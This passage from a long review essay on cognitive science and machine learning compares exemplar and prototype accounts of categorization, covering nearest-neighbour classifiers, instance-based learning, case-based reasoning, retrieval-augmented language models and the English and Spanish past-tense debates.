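A different result does concern training examples. Gershman and colleagues review a proof by Irie and colleagues about linear layers, which multiply an input by a table of weights and are a basic component of most networks. The usual training method, gradient descent, changes the weights after each example by the product of the layer's input and an error signal. If *W*₀ is the starting table, *x*ₙ the layer's input on training step *n* and *e*ₙ the error signal on that step, the trained layer's output for a new input *x* is:

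*y* = *x* · *W*₀ + Σₙ (*x* · *x*ₙ) · *e*ₙ

Apart from what the starting weights contribute, this is a similarity-weighted sum over every training step, with errors in place of stored contents. An example that caused no error adds nothing, as in ALCOVE. The similarity is a plain product with no cube or exponential, so many weak matches can outweigh a strong one unless earlier layers have made unrelated inputs very different. The formula applies to one layer at a time, and the inputs to a deep layer change as the layers before it learn. Above all, the formula holds for any linear layer trained this way, including one that has learned a simple rule, so we cannot use it to tell whether a network's answer depends on a few particular examples or on what thousands of them have in common.

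## Programs that keep their examples

Computer scientists have also built programs that classify items by comparing them with stored examples, mostly without asking whether people think that way. They wanted the programs to be accurate on new items, so their results are good evidence of how far a learner can generalize from examples alone.

The simplest of these programs is the nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores every training example with its label and gives a new item the label of the closest stored example, much as the GCM does at high sensitivity. It reproduces the label of every training example, even the wrong labels, because each example's closest match is itself. The only exceptions are identical examples with different labels. Few learners memorize so completely, but there is a limit to how much this can hurt its accuracy on new items.

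### How good a single neighbour is

Some errors are unavoidable. Suppose 90 percent of mushrooms with a certain size and colour are edible and the rest are poisonous. A classifier given only size and colour makes the fewest errors by labelling all of these mushrooms edible, which is wrong for 10 percent of them. Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error.

With unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour classifier has stored a mushroom almost identical to the new one. The stored mushroom is edible with a probability of 0.9, and so is the new one. The classifier errs when the two differ, which happens with a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. If *R*\* is the Bayes error and *R* is the nearest-neighbour error with unlimited data, then for two categories:

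*R*\* ≤ *R* ≤ 2*R*\*(1 − *R*\*)

A classifier that uses only the nearest neighbour therefore errs at most twice as often as the best possible classifier, even with more than two categories. Cover and Hart remarked that, in this sense, the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. As its store of examples grows, a program can approach the lowest possible error rate by taking a majority vote among several neighbours, provided that the number of neighbours also grows, but more slowly than the store.

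The theorem assumes that the stored examples and the new items come independently from the same source, so it gives no guarantee about items unlike any in training, such as Conaway and Kurtz's large dark squares. Cover and Hart also required the probability of each label to vary smoothly from item to item. *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) explains that they allowed breaks only at items common enough to recur exactly. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, gave proofs that do not need this condition.

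Nobody can remove the need for unlimited data, and with many features the nearest neighbour may be far away. Suppose 1,000 examples are spread evenly over features that run from 0 to 1. With two features, a square with sides of 0.03 contains one example on average. With ten features, the equivalent box needs sides of 0.50, half the range of every feature. For a box with sides of 0.03 to contain one example on average, there would have to be about a million billion examples. Real data often require fewer, because features tend to vary together and some are irrelevant. A program that learns to ignore the irrelevant features, as ALCOVE does, has fewer dimensions to cover with examples.

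### Which examples to keep

A program that stores every example needs a lot of memory, and some of those examples may make it less accurate. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (Aha, Kibler and Albert, 1991) compares three programs that differ in which examples they keep.

IB1 is a nearest-neighbour classifier that keeps every example. It rescales the features to the same range before comparing examples. Aha and colleagues proved that IB1 can learn any category whose boundary has a finite length, with almost all its errors in a thin band along that boundary. A longer boundary requires more examples, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of features. IB1 cannot learn to tell even numbers from odd ones when the number itself is the only feature, because the nearest neighbours of 98 are 97 and 99, which are both odd.

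IB2 keeps an example only if it misclassifies that example on arrival. Most of the examples it keeps lie near the boundary between categories, where they are most useful, since examples deep inside a category do little to locate that boundary.

This policy works badly when the data contain errors. Aha and colleagues added noise by giving each feature value a 10 percent chance of being replaced with a random one. In one run IB2 kept 76 of 250 examples, and 20 of the 76 were noisy. A corrupted example usually disagrees with its neighbours, so IB2 misclassifies it and stores it. The stored example then causes IB2 to misclassify good examples, which it stores too.

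IB3 tests each saved example before using it to classify. It records how often the example would have given the right label to later examples near it, and compares that accuracy with how common the example's category is. IB3 starts using the example if its accuracy is significantly higher and deletes it if significantly lower. It accepted one example that was right only 46 percent of the time, because the example's category made up 12 percent of the data. On the same noisy training set, IB3 classified with 25 examples, none of them noisy.

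The table gives the percentage of new items that each program classified correctly and, in brackets, the percentage of training examples it stored. C4 builds a decision tree, which replaces the examples with a branching series of questions about features.

| Task | IB1 | IB2 | IB3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a US representative, from votes | 91.8 (100) | 90.9 (11.1) | 91.6 (7.4) | 95.5 |
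| Site of a primary tumour | 34.7 (100) | 32.9 (71.3) | 38.6 (16.4) | 37.8 |
| Digit on a faulty display | 70.5 (100) | 62.4 (41.5) | 71.7 (28.7) | 68.3 |
| Type of noisy waveform | 75.2 (100) | 69.6 (32.5) | 73.8 (14.6) | 70.7 |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7 (100) | 71.4 (30.4) | 78.0 (7.7) | 75.5 |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7 (100) | 55.9 (36.0) | 80.5 (7.5) | 78.2 |

The best possible accuracy is known to be 74 percent for the display and 86 percent for the waveforms, so the lowest possible error rates are 26 and 14 percent. IB1's error rates of 29.5 and 24.8 percent are less than twice those minimums, although the theorem does not guarantee this for training sets of 200 and 300 examples.

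The Hungarian data are the strongest evidence for discarding examples. IB3 stored the records of about 19 of the 250 patients and was right 80.5 percent of the time, nearly 22 percentage points more than IB1, which stored them all. Aha and colleagues attribute IB1's poor result to the amount of noise in these records.

*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) relates such policies to the psychological debate. Methods that keep boundary cases, such as IB2, resemble exemplar theories because they memorize exceptions. Methods that delete examples whose category differs from that of their neighbours resemble prototype theories, because they leave each category with a smooth core. IB3 is closer to the second group, though it still keeps only real examples.

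IB3 evaluates an example by whether its neighbours agree with it, so it cannot distinguish noise from a small group of genuine exceptions. The table shows little of this weakness.

### Exceptions in language

Language is full of small groups of exceptions. The letters "ea" sound different in "heart" and "bead", and a program that deletes "heart" as untypical may go on to mispronounce "hearty". Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, tested in 1999 whether deleting such examples costs accuracy. They used four tasks:

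- working out how to pronounce a letter from the three letters on either side
- labelling a word's part of speech
- finding simple noun phrases
- deciding whether a phrase such as "with a fork" belongs to the verb or the noun in "eats pizza with a fork"

The data sets ranged from about 24,000 examples to more than a million. The program was a version of IB1 that gives more weight to features that reduce uncertainty about the answer.

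Daelemans and colleagues used two measures of how exceptional each example was. Typicality was the example's average similarity to its own category divided by its average similarity to the other categories, an idea that goes back to Rosch and Mervis. Prediction strength was how often an example had the same label as another example when it was that example's nearest neighbour. They then deleted between 1 and 50 percent of the training examples, starting with either the most exceptional or the most regular.

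Deleting examples never improved accuracy. On pronunciation, removing even 1 percent by any of the criteria made the program significantly less accurate. On parts of speech, removing the most exceptional 1 percent significantly reduced accuracy, but the program could lose 5 to 10 percent of the most regular examples without a significant loss. Noun phrases were a partial exception, since the program could do without the 30 percent of examples with the lowest prediction strength.

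The explanation is that these categories are scattered. In the pronunciation data, 36 percent of the examples had a nearest neighbour from another category, and 60 percent had at most five neighbours from their own category closer than the first from another. When the program used exceptional examples as nearest neighbours, they still led to right answers more often than wrong ones.

Recall does not explain most of these results, at least on the task with verbs and nouns. Only 5.1 percent of the 2,390 items in one of the task's test sets had appeared in training, yet the program averaged 83.5 percent correct on the task. Experienced annotators who saw the same four words agreed with the reference answers 88.2 percent of the time.

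Other ways of reducing the influence of exceptions mostly lowered accuracy too. When the program classified cases by a vote among five neighbours, its accuracy on the verb-or-noun task fell from 83.5 to 75.7 percent. The decision tree C5.0, a successor of C4, scored 80.9 percent on that task. On pronunciation, C5.0 scored 92.5 percent, compared with 93.5 for the program that kept everything. Its score rose to 93.3 when the researchers stopped it from pruning branches that cover few examples, so pruning caused most of the gap. On parts of speech, C5.0 was ahead by a tiny but significant margin.

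Keeping every example made the program slow, however. It took about 40 minutes to classify one pronunciation test set, while a tree that compressed the same examples took nine seconds and was only slightly less accurate.

Forgetting examples helped IB3 on the heart data but hurt the language program, probably because an odd patient record in noisy data is a poor guide to the next patient, while other words often share an odd spelling. A program cannot distinguish these cases from a single odd example, so it has to check whether similar ones turn up.

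### Storing averages instead

A program can also save space by merging examples. A nearest-centroid classifier, the machine-learning counterpart of a prototype model, keeps only each category's average. But an average can fall closer to another category's members than to its own. In the earlier example, with A's members at 1, 2 and 9 and B's at 5, 6 and 7, A's average is 4, which is closer to B's member at 5 than to any member of A. Aha and colleagues made this objection to a program by Gary Bradshaw that averages each correctly classified example with the stored one that matched it. The merged example may not belong to the category it is stored under, which cannot happen in a program that stores only real examples.

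Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen developed in the 1980s, reduces the problem by giving each category several movable points. Each training example pulls the nearest point closer if their labels match and pushes it away if they do not. With two points for A, the program could place one near 1.5 and the other near 9. It would then classify a new item at 8.5 as A. By contrast, Salzberg (1991) describes instance-based learning as storing points and never changing them.

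Another solution is to change the feature space. In the prototypical networks that Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, a neural network converts each item into a point, and the average of a few labelled points represents a category. Training adjusts the network so that new items land near the right average. If the network can bring A's scattered members together, a single average is enough, and the program can discard the examples after averaging them. What the network learned from earlier categories then largely replaces stored exceptions.

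### When the old answer does not fit

All these programs answer with a label that the stored examples already had. Cooks and engineers often need an answer that no earlier case contains, and case-based reasoning is a family of methods for adapting old solutions to such new problems. Aamodt and Plaza's *Case-Based Reasoning* (1994) divides the process into four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the result if it fails, and retain what may be useful later.

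Kristian Hammond's 1980s program CHEF applied these steps to Szechwan recipes. Someone might ask it for a beef and broccoli stir-fry.

1. **Retrieve.** CHEF has no such recipe, but it finds one for beef with green beans, which meets most of the request.
2. **Reuse.** It replaces the beans with broccoli and adds a step for chopping the broccoli.
3. **Revise.** It runs the new recipe through a simulation, and the broccoli comes out soggy. CHEF's causal rules trace the fault to liquid that the beef releases in the pan, so it changes the recipe to fry the two separately and combine them at the end.
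4. **Retain.** It stores the corrected recipe, along with a warning about frying meat and crisp vegetables together. When someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, CHEF can avoid the problem from the start.

The recipe for beef with green beans contains little of the knowledge that CHEF needed here. It lists ingredients and steps but doesn't specify which vegetables can replace beans, which ones need chopping, or what liquid does to broccoli. Since the recipe worked, it also doesn't show how a similar one could fail. Hammond had to supply all this as general knowledge about cooking. A larger collection of recipes would make a close match more likely, but when the match is imperfect, something other than the recipe must determine which differences matter.

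Aamodt and Plaza describe two ways of adapting a case. A program can change the old solution using rules about the differences between the old and new problems, as CHEF does when it swaps ingredients. It can also store the reasoning behind the old solution and repeat that reasoning on the new problem. Both require more than an item and its label. For simple classification, a program can ignore the differences and copy the label, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse.

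Many case-based programs also store generalizations. CYRUS, Janet Kolodner's program about the travels and meetings of the US secretary of state Cyrus Vance, grouped similar events under a summary of their common features. Programs can also combine cases with rules. The shipbuilder General Dynamics had a rule-based program for choosing and fitting valves, but it was brittle and hard to maintain. In 1990 the company replaced it with a case-based program and used the old rules to organize the cases. From December 1990 to September 1991 the new program handled 20,000 problems and cut costs by about 10 percent.

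### An example store for a language model

CHEF's designer had to specify what makes two recipes similar, but a neural network can learn a similarity measure from data. In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) at Stanford and Facebook added a store of examples to a language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text. They used a learned similarity measure to search the store.

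They first trained the network in the usual way, then ran it over its training text once more. At each position they saved two things: the list of numbers with which the network represented the preceding text, and the word that came next. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, this produced 103 million entries. To predict a word in a new text, the program finds the 1,024 entries whose preceding text is most similar. It then calculates:

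support for word *y* = Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ), summed over the retrieved entries followed by *y*

Here *d*ᵢ is the squared distance between the new text's representation and entry *i*'s. Dividing each word's support by the total turns it into a probability. This is almost the GCM's summed similarity, with words as the categories. Finally, the program mixes the result with the network's own prediction:

final probability = *λ* · (probability from the store) + (1 − *λ*) · (probability from the network)

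Suppose the program retrieves three entries. One is followed by "London" and has a squared distance of 1, and two are followed by "Paris" and have a squared distance of 2 each. The support is 0.37 for "London" and 0.27 for "Paris", so the store gives "London" a probability of 0.58. If the network gives it 0.20 and *λ* is 0.25, the best value for the Wikipedia articles, the final probability is 0.29.

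Khandelwal and colleagues measured accuracy by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The store reduced perplexity on new articles from 18.65 to 16.12, although it contained only text on which the network had already trained. Many of the largest improvements involved names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicated a training sentence, so some of the gain was close to recall. But matching short sequences of words exactly, without the network's representations, reduced perplexity by only about 0.2, so most of the gain depended on the learned similarity measure.

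A larger store could substitute for training on more text. A network trained on 100 million words and word fragments had a perplexity of 19.59 on another Wikipedia collection. Training on about 3 billion reduced this to 15.17, but giving the first network a store of those 3 billion instead reduced it to 13.73. The substitution worked less well for a new kind of text. A store of books improved a Wikipedia-trained network's perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, while a network trained on books reached 11.89 without a store.

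Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that learning which texts are similar is easier than predicting the next word. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) complicates that explanation, since its experiments recovered 55 percent of the benefit without retrieving anything, by combining the outputs of two parts of the network's final layer. An approximate search for neighbours also worked better than an exact one, possibly because it kept the program from relying too heavily on particular entries. The rest of the benefit depended on adjusting how quickly an entry's influence falls with distance, which sensitivity controls in the GCM.

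Much of the gain from the store came from using the network's own representations better, so the gain does not measure how much the network had failed to memorize. The 2019 network also had only 247 million weights, far fewer than today's leading language models. A store may add less to a network that can retain more rare facts in its weights.

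## The English past tense as one mechanism or two

Daelemans and colleagues found that a program does better on language when it keeps exceptional words, because the exceptions tend to come in small groups. English verbs also include small groups of exceptions, but thousands of verbs follow one pattern, which speakers extend to almost any new verb. Since 1986, linguists and psychologists have argued over whether one memory for verbs can produce both kinds of behaviour, or whether speakers also need a rule.

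### Regular verbs, irregular families and "goed"

A regular verb adds *-ed*, which has three pronunciations that depend only on the verb's last sound. It is a separate syllable after a *t* or *d* sound, as in "patted". Otherwise it is a *t* sound after voiceless consonants, as in "sacked", and a *d* sound after vowels and voiced consonants, as in "showed" and "sagged".

About 180 English verbs are irregular. A few, such as go–went, follow no pattern, but most belong to families that form the past tense in the same way. Sing–sang and ring–rang belong to one family, cling–clung and sting–stung to another, and verbs that do not change, such as "hit" and "cut", to a third.

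Jean Berko showed in 1958 that children can extend the regular pattern to invented words, or nonce words. Children who were taught the verb "rick" tended to say "ricked" for the past tense. They cannot have remembered "ricked", because they had never heard it.

Children also apply the regular pattern to irregular verbs, whose past tenses have to be recalled from memory. They often say "came" and "went" correctly at first, then begin to say "comed" and "goed", and later return to the correct forms. Psychologists call these errors overregularization and describe the course of learning as U-shaped. The change is gradual, and a child may say both "came" and "comed" in the same conversation. Children rarely make the opposite error of applying an irregular pattern to a regular verb, such as using "pang" as the past tense of "ping".

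### One network for every verb

Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, argued that children can behave as if they knew a rule without having one. They compared this to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern forms when balls of wax press on one another, even though the wax contains no statement of the pattern.

Their network represented a word by its overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has the triples start–k–a, k–a–m and a–m–end. They described each triple by broader features, such as a vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, so that similar words would share features. The network used the same 460 features for the input verb and the output past tense, and connected every input feature to every output feature.

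On each trial, the network receives a verb, switches on some of the output features, and compares them with the correct past tense. If a feature is off but should be on, the learning procedure adds 1 to its connections from all the verb's features. If the feature is on but should be off, the procedure subtracts 1. All the connections start at zero, so the similarity-weighted sum for linear layers takes a simple form here. For each output feature, a new verb produces the total of all past corrections to that feature, each multiplied by the number of features the new verb shares with the verb that prompted it. (The full model also adjusts a threshold for each output feature.)

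The network could therefore be described as an exemplar model. Rumelhart and McClelland considered that description and the opposite one, in which the whole network is a single large rule. They thought neither was quite right, because similar verbs blend together in the same connections and reinforce one another.

They first trained the network on ten very frequent verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. They then added 410 verbs, of which 334 were regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. The network did well on the frequent irregular verbs at first. From about the eleventh pass to the thirtieth it favoured overregularized forms, and then it slowly recovered.

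A small network with eight units shows why this happens. Each pattern consists of a number from 1 to 3, a number from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to keep the first two numbers and swap 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same. After 20 trials each on the exception and one regular pattern, the network got each output unit right about 90 percent of the time. Rumelhart and McClelland then added the other 16 regular patterns. Eight of the 17 regular patterns contain a 7, and all eight train the network to replace it with 8. After ten passes through the full set, the network applied the rule to the exception, and after 40 it still got the exception wrong more than half the time. After 500 it was nearly always right, because it had built up strong connections from 1 and 4 to 7.

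The full network was also tested on 86 verbs that were not in its training set, and it got more than 90 percent of their past-tense features right. It produced both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", and both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep". But it also produced "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat". Rumelhart and McClelland replied that children also make mistakes, since Berko's young participants gave the regular form for only 51 percent of her made-up verbs.

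### A rule and a memory

In their long rebuttal, *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince (1988) counted the network's failures on the 72 new regular verbs. For 24 of them, or 33 percent, the network had either no strong candidate or a strong candidate that was wrong. This count is strict, because for 12 of the 24 the correct form was also a strong candidate. The other 12 were ordinary verbs, including "jump" and "pump", for which the network had no strong correct answer.

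Pinker and Prince attributed such failures to the network's design. The network learns connections between particular sound features and has no way to represent "any verb". If a new verb shares few features with the training verbs, or its features point to conflicting answers, the network may give the correct form little support. A speaker with the rule "add *-ed* to the verb" can apply it whatever the verb sounds like.

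They raised other objections too:

- The network has no place for the identity of a word, so it cannot give "ring" and "wring" their different past tenses, "rang" and "wrung".
- Words that differ only in the order of two sounds, such as "slit" and "silt", have no triples in common. Yet two different words in the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" and "algalgal", have exactly the same triples.
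- The network could easily learn to reverse the sounds of every word, which no human language does to mark the past tense.
- The U-shaped curve came from the training schedule. The network began to overregularize when hundreds of mostly regular verbs suddenly arrived, but the proportion of regular verbs in speech to children stays about the same while they are learning.

Pinker and Prince proposed instead that speakers use two routes, storing irregular past tenses in memory and forming regular ones by rule. A stored form takes precedence over the rule, so someone who remembers "went" does not say "goed". A child who knows the rule but fails to retrieve "went" will say "goed", so the theory can explain overregularization without a change in the mixture of verbs.

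In this theory, irregular verbs are stored in a memory where resemblances between them make them easier to remember. Pinker and Prince drew on Rosch and Mervis, who had found that people learn artificial categories more easily when the members have a family resemblance. Pinker and Prince argued that irregular verbs survive if people can remember them, either because the verbs are frequent or because they sound like other irregular verbs. The ten most frequent English verbs are all irregular, and irregular verbs tend to become regular as they grow rarer. Resemblance to existing irregular verbs can occasionally lead a speaker to give a new verb an irregular past tense. The theory therefore accepts something close to an exemplar model for irregular verbs.

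The two-mechanism account denies that regular verbs work this way. "Flow" and "glow" are regular, although they sound as much like "blow" and "grow" as those two sound like each other. Regular verbs such as "peep" and "reap" do not seem to draw "weep" and "creep" away from "wept" and "crept". And "walked" is no better a past tense of "walk" than "genuflected" is of "genuflect". Some patients with brain damage have more trouble with regular verbs and others with irregular ones, which also suggests two mechanisms, although other researchers have questioned those results.

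### Regular verbs have neighbours too

If one rule produces all regular past tenses, a new verb's resemblance to other regular verbs should not affect how good its *-ed* form sounds. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes tested this in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (2003). They also built a program, the Minimal Generalization Learner, which learns many rules instead of one.

The program starts from individual verbs and their past tenses. When two verbs change in the same way, it forms a rule that keeps only what their sounds have in common. *Are we there yet?* (Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2019) gives the example of "read", "lead" and "breed", which yield a rule that changes the vowel between *r* or *l* and a final *d*. For the made-up verb "gleed", this rule produces "gled", while a rule based on verbs such as "want" and "need" produces "gleeded". Each rule's confidence score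 depends on how often the rule is right and how many verbs it could apply to.

The program also learns regular rules, some broader than others. One might add a *t* sound after any voiceless consonant, and another only after *f*, *s* or *sh*. Verbs that end in those three sounds are all regular, so the narrower rule is extremely reliable. Albright and Hayes called such groups of verbs islands of reliability. They invented verbs that fell in an island for regular forms, an island for irregular forms, both or neither, and asked people to produce past tenses and rate suggested ones.

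People rated regular forms higher when the verb was in a regular island, and irregular forms higher when it was in an irregular island. The influence of irregular verbs doesn't fully explain the first result, because people also rated regular forms lower for verbs in no island than for verbs in regular islands. This was evidence against the two-route theory's single uniform rule.

The results were no better for a theory based purely on similarity. Albright and Hayes's rule learner matched people's ratings better than an analogical model based on the GCM did. Summed similarity counts resemblances anywhere in the word, so the analogical model could not isolate the one property, such as a final *s*, that reliably predicts how a group of verbs forms the past tense. It also favoured some implausible past tenses because of a single very similar verb. An exemplar model that learned to attend to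 the ends of verbs, as ALCOVE learns to attend to shape, might avoid the first problem.

The rule learner has a weakness too. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained it on real verbs and found that it always preferred a regular past tense, even for irregular verbs in the training set. The program can estimate how good "gled" sounds, but it needs a separate memory to produce "went".

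### Better networks, weaker evidence about people

Kirov and Cotterell ran the rule learner as a comparison for an encoder–decoder network, a type that researchers had developed for translation. One part processes the verb's sounds in order, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time, using the verb's sounds again as needed. The network can distinguish "slit" from "silt" without triples of sounds, while still using what it has learned about each sound.

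They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and held back a tenth for the final test. Each verb appeared once in every pass through the data, however common it was, because there is evidence that people generalize by the number of different words that show a pattern (type frequency) rather than by how often each word occurs (token frequency). The table gives the percentage of past tenses that were exactly right.

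| Verbs | Network, training verbs | Network, new verbs | Rule learner, training verbs | Rule learner, new verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 99.9 | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Irregular | 97.6 | 28.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 99.8 | 95.1 | 96.0 | 94.5 |

The network recalled nearly all the irregular verbs it had seen and still handled new regular verbs correctly. It got 28.6 percent of new irregular verbs right, which is not really a failure, since someone who has never heard "threw" would reasonably say "throwed". The few it got right mostly resembled verbs in the training set. It produced "retold", "partook" and "withdrew" after learning "told", "took" and "drew", and "slung" after learning "flung" and "clung".

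This performance answered the objection that networks could not learn the past tense. The new network also produced no blends such as "ated", and a single network could learn several verb forms at once. The new network still could not distinguish words that sound the same, although giving each word a label would solve this.

It was less clear whether the network learned the way children do. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training data the same throughout and did not see an overall U-shaped curve, but the network did switch back and forth on individual verbs. It produced "clinged" on the fifth pass through the data, "clung" on the eleventh and "clinged" again on the fourteenth before settling on "clung". Researchers have reported similar switching in children.

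Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network's probabilities with how often Albright and Hayes's participants produced each past tense of the nonce verbs. The rank correlations were 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, while the rule learner's were 0.35 and 0.36.

That advantage came from a single trained network. Corkery and colleagues trained 20 copies with different random starting weights, half on a slightly larger set of verbs. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's network was near the top of both ranges.

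People differ too, so each network might represent one person. Corkery and colleagues therefore trained 50 networks, drew 100 answers from each for every nonce verb, and pooled the answers. The table compares rank correlations with the past tenses people produced and with the ratings people gave.

| Human data | Past tense | Rule learner | Single network, average | 50 networks pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
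| Produced | Regular | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Produced | Irregular | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Ratings | Regular | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Ratings | Irregular | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Pooling improved results for regular forms but worsened them for irregular ones. When Corkery and colleagues also included linear correlations, the older rule learner matched the human data best on six of eight measures.

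The networks produced too many irregular forms. For four of the nonce verbs, the pooled networks preferred an irregular past tense, whereas people nearly always preferred the regular one. One network changed "stip" to "stup", although the verbs it represented as most similar to "stip", such as "strip" and "grip", are regular. So a network's output for a verb does not always follow the pattern of that verb's nearest neighbours, even in the network's own feature space.

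Corkery and colleagues also checked whether they had trained the networks for too long. After only ten passes through the data, the networks' correlations with people on nonce verbs were higher, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones, but the networks could produce the past tense of only 6.5 percent of the real irregular verbs. As they memorized the real verbs, their treatment of nonce verbs became somewhat less like that of English speakers, who know "went" and "sang" and still treat nonce verbs sensibly.

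Payne and Kodner (2025) reached a similar conclusion about newer networks in *Some innate characteristics of neural network models of morphological inflection*. They argue that accuracy has improved greatly, but that the networks still produce too many irregular forms and do not follow the course of children's learning. They suspect these traits are lasting, since better designs have not removed them.

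### An irregular pattern in Spanish

Most of this evidence comes from the English past tense. An irregular pattern in about 7 percent of Spanish verbs provides a different test. "Salir", to leave, has the stem "sal-" in "sales" (you leave) but "salg-" in "salgo" (I leave). The stem "salg-" also appears throughout the present subjunctive, a set of forms used after phrases such as "it is necessary that". Neither sound nor meaning explains why the "I" form shares its stem with the subjunctive.

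In 2015, Andrew Nevins and colleagues tested whether Spanish speakers extend this pattern. Participants read invented forms such as "llutes" (you) and "lluso" (I), then completed "it is necessary that you ...". The irregular pattern requires the stem of "lluso", but the 107 participants used the irregular stem only 33 percent of the time.

In the 2026 version of *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney gave the same items to transformers from an earlier study of Spanish verbs. The share of irregular verbs in training ranged from 10 percent, close to the real figure, to 90 percent. The networks produced the irregular stem 43 to 49 percent of the time. People gave almost two regular answers for every irregular one, while the networks with the realistic training set were close to an even split. The networks had not necessarily learned the pattern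 better than people, because both stems are visible in the question and choosing between them at random would score 50 percent.

Those networks were also more likely to give an irregular answer when the nonce verb sounded like real irregular verbs. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues measured this resemblance with a summed similarity derived from Nosofsky's model. The same measure did not predict people's answers. However, the items may have given people little chance to use analogy, because Nevins and colleagues had deliberately invented stem changes that would not remind people of real verbs. In a study of a similar Italian pattern, about 60 percent of people preferred the irregular form when choosing between two forms.

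Another study by the same team, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), compared five kinds of transformer and analyzed each verb form separately. With 10 percent irregular verbs in training, the three better designs produced 68 to 70 percent of the forms of new real verbs correctly, and the other two 53 and 59 percent. The three better designs also correctly grouped the "I" form with the subjunctive. With nonce verbs, however, they extended the irregular stem across the subjunctive but not to the "I" form. People extended it more readily to the "I" form than to the subjunctive, a preference that none of the five kinds of transformer reproduced.

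In the same comparison, the networks depended heavily on frequency. When irregular verbs made up 90 percent of the training set, accuracy on irregular verbs rose to between 88 and 90 percent, but accuracy on regular verbs fell to between 24 and 29 percent, even though regular Spanish verbs simply keep the same stem. Kate McCurdy and colleagues found a related problem with German plurals in 2020. Their networks gave the ending *-e* to about 80 percent of made-up nouns, compared with 45 percent for people.

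### Losing exceptions without new data

Pinker and Prince had objected that Rumelhart and McClelland produced the U-shaped curve by changing the training data. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (Sabatelli, 2026) shows that a network can lose exceptions and recover them even when the data stay the same. Its network learns to draw a smooth wave rather than to form verbs, and one stretch of the wave is raised by 0.8 units. The network has learned the exception if it draws that stretch 0.8 above the ordinary wave, and it has overregularized if it draws the ordinary wave there.

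With exceptions making up about 15 percent of the data, the network's output on the stretch first rose to about 0.65. It then fell to 0.43 while the network's fit to the rest of the wave kept improving, and finally rose close to 0.8. The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. It was about 0.5 deep when they made up 2.5 percent of the data, and it almost vanished at 40 percent.

A dip of this kind therefore does not prove that a learner has discovered a rule or that its experience has changed. But Sabatelli tried four curves, and on one of them the network learned the exceptions without any real setback. All the exceptions also lay side by side and differed from the rule in the same way, which makes them more like the sing–sang family than like "went". Kirov and Cotterell found no overall U-shape with real verbs, and that is still more direct evidence about language than results from curves.

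### What each side has to concede

Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), reviewing the debate after 25 years, thought it unclear who had won. Supporters of the two-route account can no longer argue that a network without a built-in rule must fail at the past tense. They also have to explain why some regular forms sound better than others. They could do so by adding narrower rules, as Albright and Hayes did, or by accepting that people store some regular forms too. Either change would make regular verbs less different from irregular ones than Pinker and Prince supposed.

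Supporters of a single mechanism have to concede that near-perfect accuracy on real verbs is poor evidence that a network generalizes as people do. Networks with the same accuracy can produce different past tenses for nonce verbs, and they produce irregular forms that few people would choose. Pinker and Prince's point about a default is also still partly right. People fall back on the regular pattern when a verb is unfamiliar, whereas the Spanish networks tended to use whichever pattern was common in training.

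Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether their single network had developed separate internal paths for regular and irregular verbs. Its accuracy shows that a network can learn the past tense without a built-in division, but training might have produced one.

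## Rocks and photographs as tests of both theories

Researchers who model the past tense can write every verb as a string of sounds, and psychologists who use dot patterns or geometric cards make the items themselves, so both know which features there are to compare. With a photograph of a cat, nobody knows which features people compare, or how many. Two research groups have nevertheless fitted prototype and exemplar models to pictures of real things. The group that used everyday photographs found that the two did about equally well, while the group that used pictures of rocks found a clear advantage for exemplar models.

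### Half a million judgments of photographs

In *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) had people sort 10,000 photographs into ten familiar categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection that computer scientists use to compare image classifiers. Each original is only 32 pixels square, so some are hard to make out even when enlarged. The 2,570 participants each judged about 200 photographs, giving roughly 50 judgments per photograph and 511,400 in all. Battleday and colleagues call the data set CIFAR-10H.

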